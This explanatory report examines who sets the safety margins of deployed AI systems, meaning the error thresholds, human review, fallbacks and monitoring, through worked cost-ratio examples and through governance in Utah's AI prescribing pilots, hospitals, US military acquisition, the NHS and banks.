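# Who Sets the Safety Margins of Deployed AI: Budget-Holders and Domain Experts

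## What a safety margin is and which decisions set it

The safety margin of an AI system is the gap between how an organisation expects the system to perform in use and the point at which its errors become unacceptable. It includes the checks that catch errors before they do harm. No system is always right. A fraud filter blocks some honest customers and lets some thieves through, and a tool that checks moles for skin cancer alarms some healthy people and misses some tumours. How often this happens depends partly on the technology and partly on people's decisions about how sure the system must be before anyone acts on its output, who checks that output, and how much money there is for checking. For instance, Meta chose to ban an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to the reporting collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of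 Reuters*, but someone with a different job might have chosen a different threshold.

### Two kinds of error

Systems like these give each case a score, often an estimated probability. The system or its users act on a case if its score is above a threshold. A false positive is a case the system flags but should not have, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but missed.

In an invented example, an insurer runs 10,000 claims through a fraud model, and 200 of them are fraudulent. The insurer can set the threshold low, in the middle or high.

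| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed (false negatives) | Honest claims flagged (false positives) | Honest claims left alone | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 186 | 14 | 264 | 9,536 | 278 |
| 50% | 126 | 74 | 24 | 9,776 | 98 |
| 95% | 60 | 140 | 2 | 9,798 | 142 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 95% spares 262 honest customers an investigation and lets another 126 frauds through. A better model could reduce both kinds of error, but with its current model the insurer can only reduce one by increasing the other.

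An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, so it depends on which cases are counted. At the 95% threshold, the model is wrong about 1.4% of all claims, misses 70% of the frauds, and wrongly flags 0.02% of the honest claims. An "error rate" in a sales brochure or a board paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were counted.

Having the fewest errors does not make the middle row the best. A model that flagged nothing would make only 200 errors, all of them missed frauds. That is fewer than the top row makes, though the top row catches 186 of the 200 frauds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a real app, whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that labelled everyone healthy could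 score about as well.

Adding up errors in this way treats a missed tumour and a needless check-up as equally bad, which is a judgement about harm even if nobody meant to make one. The alternative is to state explicitly how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive. This comparison is called the cost ratio, and once someone has set it, a short formula gives the best threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors.

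### Where "unacceptable" begins

In some industries, companies do not set their own limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year counts as unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares these figures with the practice of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those companies mostly name capability levels that trigger precautions, and seldom state a tolerable probability of harm.

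The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine, education or policing, to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", but it doesn't set a number. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, as of April 2026 no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling explained what level was appropriate. They expect the coming standards to deal mainly with procedure and to leave the hard choices to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. So for most AI systems, the organisations involved decide for themselves what level is acceptable.

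The other end of the gap, expected performance, is uncertain too. Tests can overstate a system's performance, the people it serves can change, and safeguards can fail. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should allow for these possibilities when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but Ziosi and colleagues report that they often do not.

### The four parts of a margin

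The margin consists of the threshold, human review, a fallback for when the system fails, and monitoring. Utah has put an unusual amount of this in writing. The state temporarily waives some of its rules so that companies can test AI in medicine. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August.

The threshold determines which cases the system acts on, and an organisation can also exclude whole classes of cases beforehand. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic's system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, but it may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

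Human review is a person's check of an AI output before or after it takes effect. Legion's terms, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes them, reduce this review in stages. For the first 250 requests, a doctor reviews each case before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and doctors must agree with the system more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month. Because 250 cases is a small sample, a system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second.

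The fallback is whatever takes over when the system cannot or should not decide. Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician at once if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, among other things, or if the patient asks. Doctronic's must hand over cases that are complex or contain conflicting information. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, a news item from an association of clinical documentation specialists, reports that it does so in 28% of cases. If that share holds, the system can relieve doctors of at most 72% of renewals, however good its recommendations are. A fallback can also be technical. ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to save earlier versions of a model so they can revert if performance drifts.

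Monitoring is how an organisation learns whether the other three parts still work. A model that performed well on last year's customers may do worse on this year's, and fraudsters adapt. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) recommends more frequent monitoring where a wrong output would hurt people more. Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic. About three months in, the state had received two and knew of no serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had attacked the system and found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. This record is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor was still authorising every prescription, so it is evidence about the system and the doctors together.

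### How a budget changes the margin

All four parts cost money. A low threshold produces more flags for someone to investigate, or turns away more paying customers. Review takes professionals' time. A fallback requires keeping people available who can still do the job, and monitoring requires paying someone to check, case by case, whether the system was right.

At a threshold of 5%, the model flags 450 claims for the insurer in the table, which needs enough investigators to review them all. Suppose the company cuts the team by two-thirds as part of general savings. The remaining staff can review 150 claims, the number the model flags at a threshold of 50%, so somebody raises the threshold to match the workload. Missed frauds rise from 14 to 74. This can happen without anyone at the budget meeting mentioning fraud or arguing that missing more of it is acceptable.

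Prices can put pressure on the safety margin in the same way. Nolla's system writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, and the service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. That price doesn't buy much of a doctor's time, so the business presumably depends on review getting lighter.

A thin margin can still be the right one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) accept that an organisation may tolerate a higher failure rate and use fewer controls where the potential harm is minor. They leave the organisation to weigh the cost of each control against the risk. A film recommender, for example, does not need a domain expert on standby. But someone still has to make that comparison, and nobody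 did so in the insurer's savings round.

### Budget-holders and domain experts

A budget-holder answers for spending, revenue or savings. Examples are a finance director, a general manager or the sponsor of a programme. A domain expert, such as a clinician, an engineer or a fraud investigator, has professional knowledge of the work the AI does or of the harm it can cause, and answers for the quality of that work. These labels describe people's responsibilities, not their character. A finance director who has lived through an expensive scandal may want a wider margin than the engineers do, and an engineer who is proud of a model may want a narrower one.

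Many people are both budget-holders and domain experts. A hospital's medical director, for example, may have clinical responsibility for patients and a savings target for the year. If the director approves a cut in human review, one cannot tell from the signature alone which responsibility led to the decision.

Experts in the same field also disagree with one another. Utah officials had several medical professionals examine the Doctronic pilot before launch and adopted many of their suggestions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still complained that nobody had consulted it, and recommended immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Because experts disagree, a manager who needs an expert's support for a decision can often find one who will give it.

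The people affected by the errors are often neither budget-holders nor experts. The ICO gives the example of a system that filters job applications. If the system wrongly lets an unqualified candidate through, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects a qualified one, the candidate loses the chance of a job and the employer loses a good recruit it will probably never hear about. Similarly, the insurer's missed frauds eventually show up in its accounts, while the 264 honest customers whose claims it delays at the lowest threshold show up there only if they complain or leave.

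### The decisions

An organisation sets its safety margin at six decision points, usually in roughly this order, though real projects go back and forth between them.

1. Someone gets the authority to accept the risk. Risk acceptance is the formal decision, by a named person or body, that the organisation may run the risk left after all precautions. In Utah the state's AI office can change or cancel the Doctronic pilot, while the medical board can only advise.
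2. Someone puts a cost on each kind of error. Skipping this step does not avoid the question, since a team that tunes a model for overall accuracy has in effect priced both errors the same.
3. The organisation makes a business case and buys the system. If the forecast savings come from employing fewer reviewers, the purchase has settled much of the human review before anyone has picked a threshold. This is also the moment to test the vendor's accuracy claims, as ICO advises.
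4. Someone sets the threshold, or leaves it where the vendor put it.
5. Someone decides to launch. The toolkit from ICO recommends writing down the tolerances for errors in the test plan, holding a "decision gate" review before the system goes live, and having senior management sign off the test results. Senior management could mean the finance director or the head of the clinical service, and the toolkit leaves that open.
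6. The organisation pays for human review and monitoring. This decision comes round again with every budget, long after the launch team has moved on, and it can undo any of the other five.

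## Who has the authority to accept the risk

Hospitals are a useful case because several organisations have surveyed them about who evaluates, chooses and approves their technology. These organisations asked different people and got different answers.

### Who decides in hospitals

In 2024 the American Hospital Association asked US hospitals who was accountable for evaluating their predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals most often named a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), another committee such as one for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%), according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. About 74% named more than one of these, and 38% named four or five.

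The survey's list of answers didn't include finance, so nobody could select it. The examples given for "senior executive" were all medical or technology posts. These figures would therefore not show a finance director who had the final say on every model. That matters more each year, because billing was the fastest-growing use. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 36% used it for billing in 2023 and 61% in 2024. Evaluating a model is also different from deciding whether to use it. For example, a committee can find that a model misses a third of sepsis cases and still have no power to switch it off.

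*The potential of the hospital-based Health Technology Assessment* (Di Bidino, Lipska and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey that did cover the decision. Some hospitals have units that assess a new technology's clinical effects, cost and practical demands before the hospital adopts it. The survey reached 41 organisations that do this work, as part of a wider survey covering 28 countries. The heads of clinical departments most often started the process (54%), and the chief executive usually made the final decision (68%). Respondents rated economic factors and the resources needed as the strongest influences on adoption, ahead of the scientific evidence. They most often rated the influence of the assessments themselves as "medium". The sample is small and self-selected, and these units mostly assess equipment and devices, though 39% also assess digital tools. Still, the results suggest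 that a domain expert commonly asks for the technology and a general manager, who is responsible for both the care and the money, decides whether to adopt it.

Finance chiefs describe a larger role for themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports on a 2025 survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association of its members at 233 US health systems. They often named chief financial officers and chief information officers as the leading decision-makers on a vendor's AI products. Cost reduction was the most common reason for investing, although only 39% of the finance chiefs expected costs to fall overall. People probably see their own part in a decision most clearly, which is a reason for caution about both this survey and the ONC figures, since chief information officers typically filled in the ONC questionnaire. Both surveys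 could be right, because a committee may evaluate the model while the finance chief picks the vendor, but it would then be unclear who accepted the errors.

Some hospitals have given a committee the power to reject AI tools. CommonSpirit, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*, the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI and dropped a vendor of AI scribes (software that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient) during contract talks. Rejection seems to be rare, since the system has 260 AI tools in use. The dispute with the vendor was over the use of patient data, so it is little evidence of how many errors the committee would tolerate.

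Other hospitals put the authority elsewhere. According to the same account, Intermountain Health has no separate AI committee. It wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams from several departments approve tools within their own field, aiming for a decision in 30 days. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, a task force assesses the risk and makes recommendations, but clinicians decide which products suit their patients, as the system's chief medical information officer explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. Task forces with the same name and members could therefore differ in whether they can block a product or only advise on it.

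### The US military: graver risks go to more senior people

In the US military, the more serious a risk is, the more senior the person who must accept it. The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) gives the method for assessing risks, and its instruction *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) lists who must accept them. Both cover software as well as hardware.

Take an invented case, a driverless supply truck. The engineers list the hazards, one of which is that the software fails to recognise a person on the road. They grade the severity of the resulting accident on a four-step scale, on which a death is "catastrophic", the top grade. Then they grade its probability, and a matrix combines the two grades into a risk level. For a fatal accident it works out like this:

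| Probability of a fatal accident | Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The head of acquisition for the military service |
| Remote | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Improbable (generally below one in a million) | Medium | The program manager |

Next the team tries to reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, and only as a last resort with warning signs, procedures and training. Someone with the right seniority must accept the remaining risk before the truck is used near people. For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must formally agree first. This is the command that represents the system's users or, during a test, the command responsible for the people exposed. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the person accepting the risk, which makes it harder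 for that person to use seniority to force agreement. The side that bears the risk therefore has something close to a veto, unlike the job applicants and insurance customers in the previous section.

The scheme is weak at the boundary between "remote" and "improbable". The program manager needs a superior's signature and the users' agreement to accept a risk rated "remote", but not one rated "improbable". The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and the lead engineer who documents the risks works for the program manager. An optimistic estimate makes the truck look safer and also keeps the decision inside the program.

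For software there is a partial remedy. The probability of a software failure is very hard to estimate, so the standard bases the required checks on how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be. Software that steers a truck with nobody able to intervene, and that could kill someone, needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the program leaves any of this out, the risk counts as high. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or send the head of acquisition a formal case for accepting a high risk, so a budget-holder can still save money on testing but cannot do so unnoticed.

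Programmes must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". Acceptable risk means risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further precautions. The scheme sets no fixed limit on the probability of a death, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on whether the right person signs for it. The severity scale puts a loss of $10 million in the same grade as a death, which sends both kinds of accident to the same signatory but doesn't price a life at $10 million.

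The wording above is from 2012, and the current version, listed as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a later change. On 4 July 2026 the Air Force also turned its program executive officers, who accept serious risks, into "portfolio acquisition executives", under the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The Pentagon wants these executives to have more freedom to move budgets and change requirements, to take calculated risks and to deliver weapons sooner, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*. If the authority to accept serious risks stays with the post, as seems likely, the person accepting them will have more control over the money and more reason to deliver quickly.

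### The English NHS: a named clinician answers for the safety case

England's National Health Service has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician registered with a professional body. The officer oversees the safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

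Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) shows how one mental health trust applies DCB0160. Staff from several disciplines hold a workshop to identify what could go wrong and grade each hazard. They then add precautions and grade the remaining risk. A low or moderate risk is acceptable, and so is a significant one if the trust can show that it has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A high or very high risk is acceptable only in exceptional cases, if an analysis of clinical risks and benefits justifies it. Otherwise the project stops until someone finds better precautions.

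The clinical safety officer reviews and approves the documents, reports unacceptable hazards to top management, and recommends whether the system should go live. Top management, for which the trust has named its chief clinical information officer and deputy chief information officer, remains accountable for patient safety. If a high risk remains, a separate governance group approves or rejects the safety case. The clinician is therefore responsible for whether the safety argument is sound, while the managers are responsible for the decision to rely on it.

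One rule in the procedure deals with people who are both budget-holders and domain experts. The trust may not give the safety officer delivery targets that could conflict, or be seen to conflict, with the duty to advise objectively. The medical director from the previous section, who is responsible for patients and has a savings target for the year, would struggle to qualify as safety officer.

The procedure is less explicit about cost than the American standard. "Reasonably practicable" is a phrase from British safety law that lets an organisation stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk they would remove, so cost does count for a significant risk. For the highest risks the test is clinical benefit. A saving alone would not meet it, though a manager might argue that the money saved will treat other patients.

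The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stricter duties in future, including for IT suppliers, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The review's focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and listed AI governance among the gaps. The consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the official entry for DCB0160, the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

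Compliance is poor. Researchers sent freedom of information requests to NHS trusts and regional care boards. Of the 14,848 digital technologies reported in use, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. These are digital tools of every kind, and most are probably not AI. The 211 organisations that responded had an average of about one full-time safety officer each, or one for every 70 technologies. Actual capacity is probably lower, since most officers have other duties. Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's post, such as chief nurse or associate medical director, although the researchers point out that these leaders have the least time for it.

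Most of these technologies may therefore lack the clinician's signature that the NHS scheme depends on. The researchers found four causes that reinforce one another: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and oversight, ineffective assurance processes, and a habit of treating the safety officer's job as an add-on to other posts. Paying for more safety officers would therefore solve only part of the problem.

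### Banks: independent challenge

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to decide who gets a loan. Best practice in banking is to have "three lines of defense", which ONC lists as front-line operations, risk management teams and internal auditors. ONC compares these with the multiple bodies that hospitals report.

Suppose a lending department wants a new credit model. The department is the first line, and it owns the model and any losses it causes. A risk team that neither built the model nor profits from its use then tests it, questions its assumptions and reports its weaknesses. Later, auditors check that both groups did what they were supposed to do. The arrangement depends on the risk team's independence, because a lending department with a sales target has reasons to believe a flattering test result.

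Even with three lines of defense, a bank needs a rule for settling disagreements between them. If the risk team objects to a model that the head of lending wants to use, the rule must establish whether the objection blocks the model or is only recorded. The bank also needs to protect the risk team's budget, because a team that can afford to test only a few models a year will approve the rest without testing them.

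The US military has a similar body for its acquisition programmes. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a team of independent technical reviewers reports critical problems directly to the head of acquisition, who approves its members to keep it free of the programme office's influence. The programme manager must then correct the problems to that official's satisfaction. Unlike in the bank example, the reviewers' findings go to someone who can overrule the programme.

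### What a second signature is worth

All of these schemes call for more than one person's judgement, at least for the more serious risks. How much protection this gives depends on the approval rule and on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly pass 20% of bad systems and wrongly block 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, a bad system passes only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A good system passes only when both are right, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% of good systems are blocked. If either reviewer's approval is enough, 36% of bad systems pass and 4% of good ones are blocked. Li and Hai (2026) explain in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that the economists Sah and Stiglitz formalised this trade-off.

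Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed systems are good and 20 are bad. Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both signatures stops about 3 more bad systems and blocks about 13 more good ones. The second signature is therefore worth requiring only if passing a bad system does more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. A manager with savings to deliver will mostly notice the 13 good systems blocked, while a clinician will mostly worry about the 3 bad ones that a single reviewer would pass, so they can disagree about the rule even if they agree about every system.

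Each additional veto also blocks more good systems. A hospital that gave four such reviewers a veto each would block 59% of good systems. A quarter of US hospitals name four bodies as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but it seems unlikely that many of them give all four a veto.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, though. Two clinicians may have trained at the same place, or both may rely on the vendor's test report. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in half of all cases and judges independently in the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5.

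| Correlation of errors | Both must approve: bad passed | Both must approve: good blocked | Either may approve: bad passed | Either may approve: good blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| 1 (always agree) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is 0.5, requiring both signatures lets through three times as many bad systems as it would if their errors were independent. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer adds expense but catches no bad systems that the first missed. The same is true of a reviewer, however well qualified, who signs whatever a colleague has signed.

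Li and Hai measured how much errors overlap among AI reviewers, which some organisations now use to check facts or code. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four kinds of task. Asking the same model again barely helped, because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Open models from different families did better, but the correlation between their underlying judgements still averaged about 0.6. Under Li and Hai's statistical model, two reviewers with that correlation, each wrong 20% of the time, would both approve about 10% of bad systems, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

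They also compared ways of choosing how many approvals a committee should require. Basing the number on how serious each of the two errors is, instead of always using a majority, reduced the committees' losses by about 13%. Also accounting for correlation between members' judgments brought the total reduction to about 16%. The committees were AI models answering test questions, and human committees may behave differently, but the results suggest deciding how serious each error is before considering which members think alike.

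A budget-holder and a domain expert have different training, so their mistakes are probably less alike than those of two experts from the same department, which favors joint approval. But the calculation assumes that each of them can tell a good system from a bad one 80% of the time. A finance director who can judge the price but not the error rate adds little to the expert's check.

### Writing down who decides

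An organisation can record its arrangements on a single page. For a model that warns of sepsis in an invented hospital, the page might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The head of the emergency department |
| Who advises? | The data team on accuracy, the nursing lead on workload, the finance director on cost |
| Who can veto? | The clinical safety officer, in writing and with reasons |
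| Who accepts the risk? | The chief medical officer, by name |
| What risk exactly? | Missing up to 15% of sepsis cases, with up to six false alarms for each correct one, while a nurse reviews every alert |
| Until when? | For 12 months, or until someone changes the model, the threshold or the number of nurses |

The last two rows matter as much as the names. Signatories know what they are agreeing to when the miss rate is stated, whereas approval of "the sepsis project" could cover almost anything. Because the acceptance lapses if the number of nurses changes, nobody can reduce the safety margin by cutting nurses without going back to the chief medical officer. The insurer in the previous section had no such rule when it raised its fraud threshold after cutting its investigators.

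The hospital could instead give the finance director the final decision, which would be defensible for a scheduling tool but odd for a sepsis tool. The page would show either choice, and it should also show who, if anyone, can overrule the veto. If the head of the emergency department can overrule it, the safety officer is really an adviser and belongs one row higher. A company about to release an AI model or a panel choosing a supplier could use the same page.

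Often nobody has accepted the risk, which is easy to miss when several committees have looked at a system. One test is to ask two people separately who accepted the risk and see whether they give the same name. Another is to read the minutes. A committee that "noted" or "discussed" an accuracy report has not accepted the risk, and someone who signed the purchase order has agreed only to the price. A signature dated after launch is a bad sign, as is a threshold that nobody remembers choosing. A third test is to ask when the body in charge last refused something. CommonSpirit can point to 17 refusals. A committee with none may have seen only excellent proposals, but more likely it has no power to refuse or doesn't know that it has this power.

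Some organisations would struggle even to list their AI systems. In the English research, 37 bodies claimed legal exemptions from answering the request, most often because of the time and cost involved, according to BMJ Group. They commonly explained that the data was inaccessible or that they had no central register. An organisation that can't list its systems can't say who accepted their risks. It has to make the list first, then record who accepted each system's risk or treat that risk as not yet accepted.

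## Putting a cost on each kind of error

The chief medical officer in the last section accepted a sepsis model that misses up to 15% of cases. Whether that is too many depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and sensible people can disagree widely about that comparison.

### One model, two best thresholds

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a serious undiagnosed illness. When the model flags a patient, a nurse does a check that costs $50 and always shows whether the patient has the illness. With a high threshold, the model misses 80 of the 200 and raises 300 false alarms. With a low threshold, it misses 30 and raises 1,500 false alarms.

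The finance director counts only the hospital's own costs. Treating a patient costs the hospital $1,000 more if it catches the illness late rather than early. A $50 check would have caught the illness early, so a miss costs the hospital a net $950. The head of the clinical service also counts the patient's lost health and earnings, which brings the cost of a miss to $49,950.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
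|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms, at $50 each | 300 | 1,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $950 | $91,000 | $103,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $49,950 | $4.01 million | $1.57 million |

The finance director should prefer the high threshold and the clinician the low one, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. The two rows of totals cover the same model, patients and errors, and differ only in which costs are counted.

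Lowering the threshold prevents 50 misses and adds 1,200 false alarms, which cost $60,000. It therefore pays if a miss costs more than $1,200 ($60,000 / 50). This makes the argument easier to settle, because the budget-holder and the domain expert only have to agree on whether a miss costs more or less than $1,200. Anyone who picks the higher threshold has in effect priced a miss below $1,200, and a colleague can ask whether they meant to.

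### The formula

The same reasoning works for a single patient. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the nurse checks, the hospital wastes C_FP when the patient turns out to be healthy, so checking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. If nobody checks, the average cost is p × C_FN. Checking is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

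p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

For the finance director, the best threshold is 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%. For the clinician, it is 50 / (50 + 49,950), or 0.1%. They disagree about the 1,250 patients whom only the low threshold flags. Fifty of these patients, or 4%, are ill, so their average risk is below the finance director's threshold and far above the clinician's.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The costs need not be in dollars; *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. If both errors cost the same, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, which standard learning methods use implicitly.

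A single threshold for every case is often a simplification. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so a miss costs more when the payment is larger. Under Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

Costs must also be measured from the same baseline, which is why the $950 leaves out the $50 that catching the patient would have cost anyway. Elkan found a baseline mistake in a published set of German credit data. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer (the lost profit), 5 to lending to a bad one (the lost loan) and 0 to a correct decision. But the table doesn't record the profit the bank makes when it grants a good loan. A bank that lends to four good customers ends up 8 better off than a bank that grants one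 good loan, refuses one good customer, grants one bad loan and refuses one bad customer, but the table shows a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should grant, but it would put a wrong figure into a business case.

### What the formula assumes

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the patients to whom the model gives a 5% risk are actually ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The ranking stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer is told that his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy.

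A change in the mix of patients can do similar damage. Suppose the vendor trained the hospital's model on data in which half the patients were ill, but only 2% of the hospital's patients are. If the ill and the healthy otherwise look the same in both places, a correction that Elkan derives turns a score of 50% into a risk of 2%. The finance director's 5% risk then corresponds to a score of about 72%. If somebody entered 5% in the software instead, the hospital would be acting on a risk of about 0.1%, which is the clinician's threshold, and would get more alerts than the finance director intended. An insurer's fraud scores need calibrating too.

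The formula also treats 80 misses as exactly 80 times as bad as one. That may be roughly right, but the same assumption is less plausible for false alarms, because a nurse who has answered dozens of them may take the next alert less seriously.

Finally, there must be enough staff to act on every alert. The insurer no longer had enough after its cuts. The low threshold produces 1,670 alerts and the high one produces 420. A hospital with only enough nurses to check 420 alerts can still calculate what more nurses would be worth, which is up to $2.4 million on the clinician's figures.

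The harm from a miss depends on how much good it would have done to catch the case, which a domain expert is more likely to know than an accountant. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of those who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If a better drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5%, with no change in the model or in anyone's values.

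### Net benefit

Medical researchers use the cost ratio to compare models as well as to set thresholds. Their measure, net benefit, is the number of true cases caught minus the number of false alarms, after converting false alarms into true cases at an exchange rate:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the best threshold according to the formula above. For the finance director t is 5%, so t / (1 − t) is 1/19, and 19 false alarms cancel out one caught case. The hospital's two settings can be compared as if they were rival models. The high setting catches 120 cases and raises 300 false alarms, which is worth as much as catching 104 cases with no false alarms (120 − 300/19). The low setting is worth 91 (170 − 1,500/19). Dividing by 10,000 patients gives net benefits of 0.0104 for the high setting and 0.0091 for the low one. For the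 clinician 999 false alarms cancel out one caught case, so the low setting is worth about 168 cases and the high one about 120. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that ordinary accuracy is the special case in which one false alarm cancels out one caught case.

Vickers and colleagues compare every model with two policies that need no model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody. In the hospital, checking nobody would cost $190,000 on the finance director's figures and checking everybody $490,000, so the model is worth having at either threshold. On the clinician's figures, checking everybody still costs $490,000, because it misses no one, and this is less than a third of the cost of using the model at the low threshold. If a miss costs $49,950 and a check only $50, the hospital should check all 10,000 patients and not buy the model.

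| Cost of a miss | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below $125 | Check nobody |
| $125 to $1,200 | Use the high threshold |
| $1,200 to about $13,800 | Use the low threshold |
| Above about $13,800 | Check everybody |

Real models can fail this comparison too. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer.

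Since people disagree about the cost ratio, researchers usually report net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* concentrates on thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as a needless referral to an expert, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as bad. Vickers and colleagues want researchers to settle the reasonable range before they judge the model. Someone who starts from the range in which the model does well is choosing the weight given to a missed cancer to suit the product.

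### Where two deciders can disagree

The finance director and the clinician disagreed about whose losses count. Two people can also disagree about the probabilities, or about how much weight each harm deserves. Finding out which kind of disagreement they have is useful because more data will settle only a disagreement about probabilities.

The clinician and the finance director may disagree about probabilities. Suppose the clinician suspects that 75 of the 1,250 disputed patients are ill, rather than 50. If the clinician is right, checking them would prevent misses worth $71,250 on the finance director's own figures, at a cost of $58,750 in false alarms. The finance director should then switch to the low threshold, even without counting the patients' losses. The hospital can find out who is right by checking a sample of these patients.

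How much worse one error is than another depends on people's values. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and who therefore regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A patient with school-age children might accept many more biopsies than that, while one who dreads invasive procedures might accept fewer. A doctor can ask each patient what they prefer, but a hospital that sets one threshold for everybody has to apply it to some patients who would have chosen a different one.

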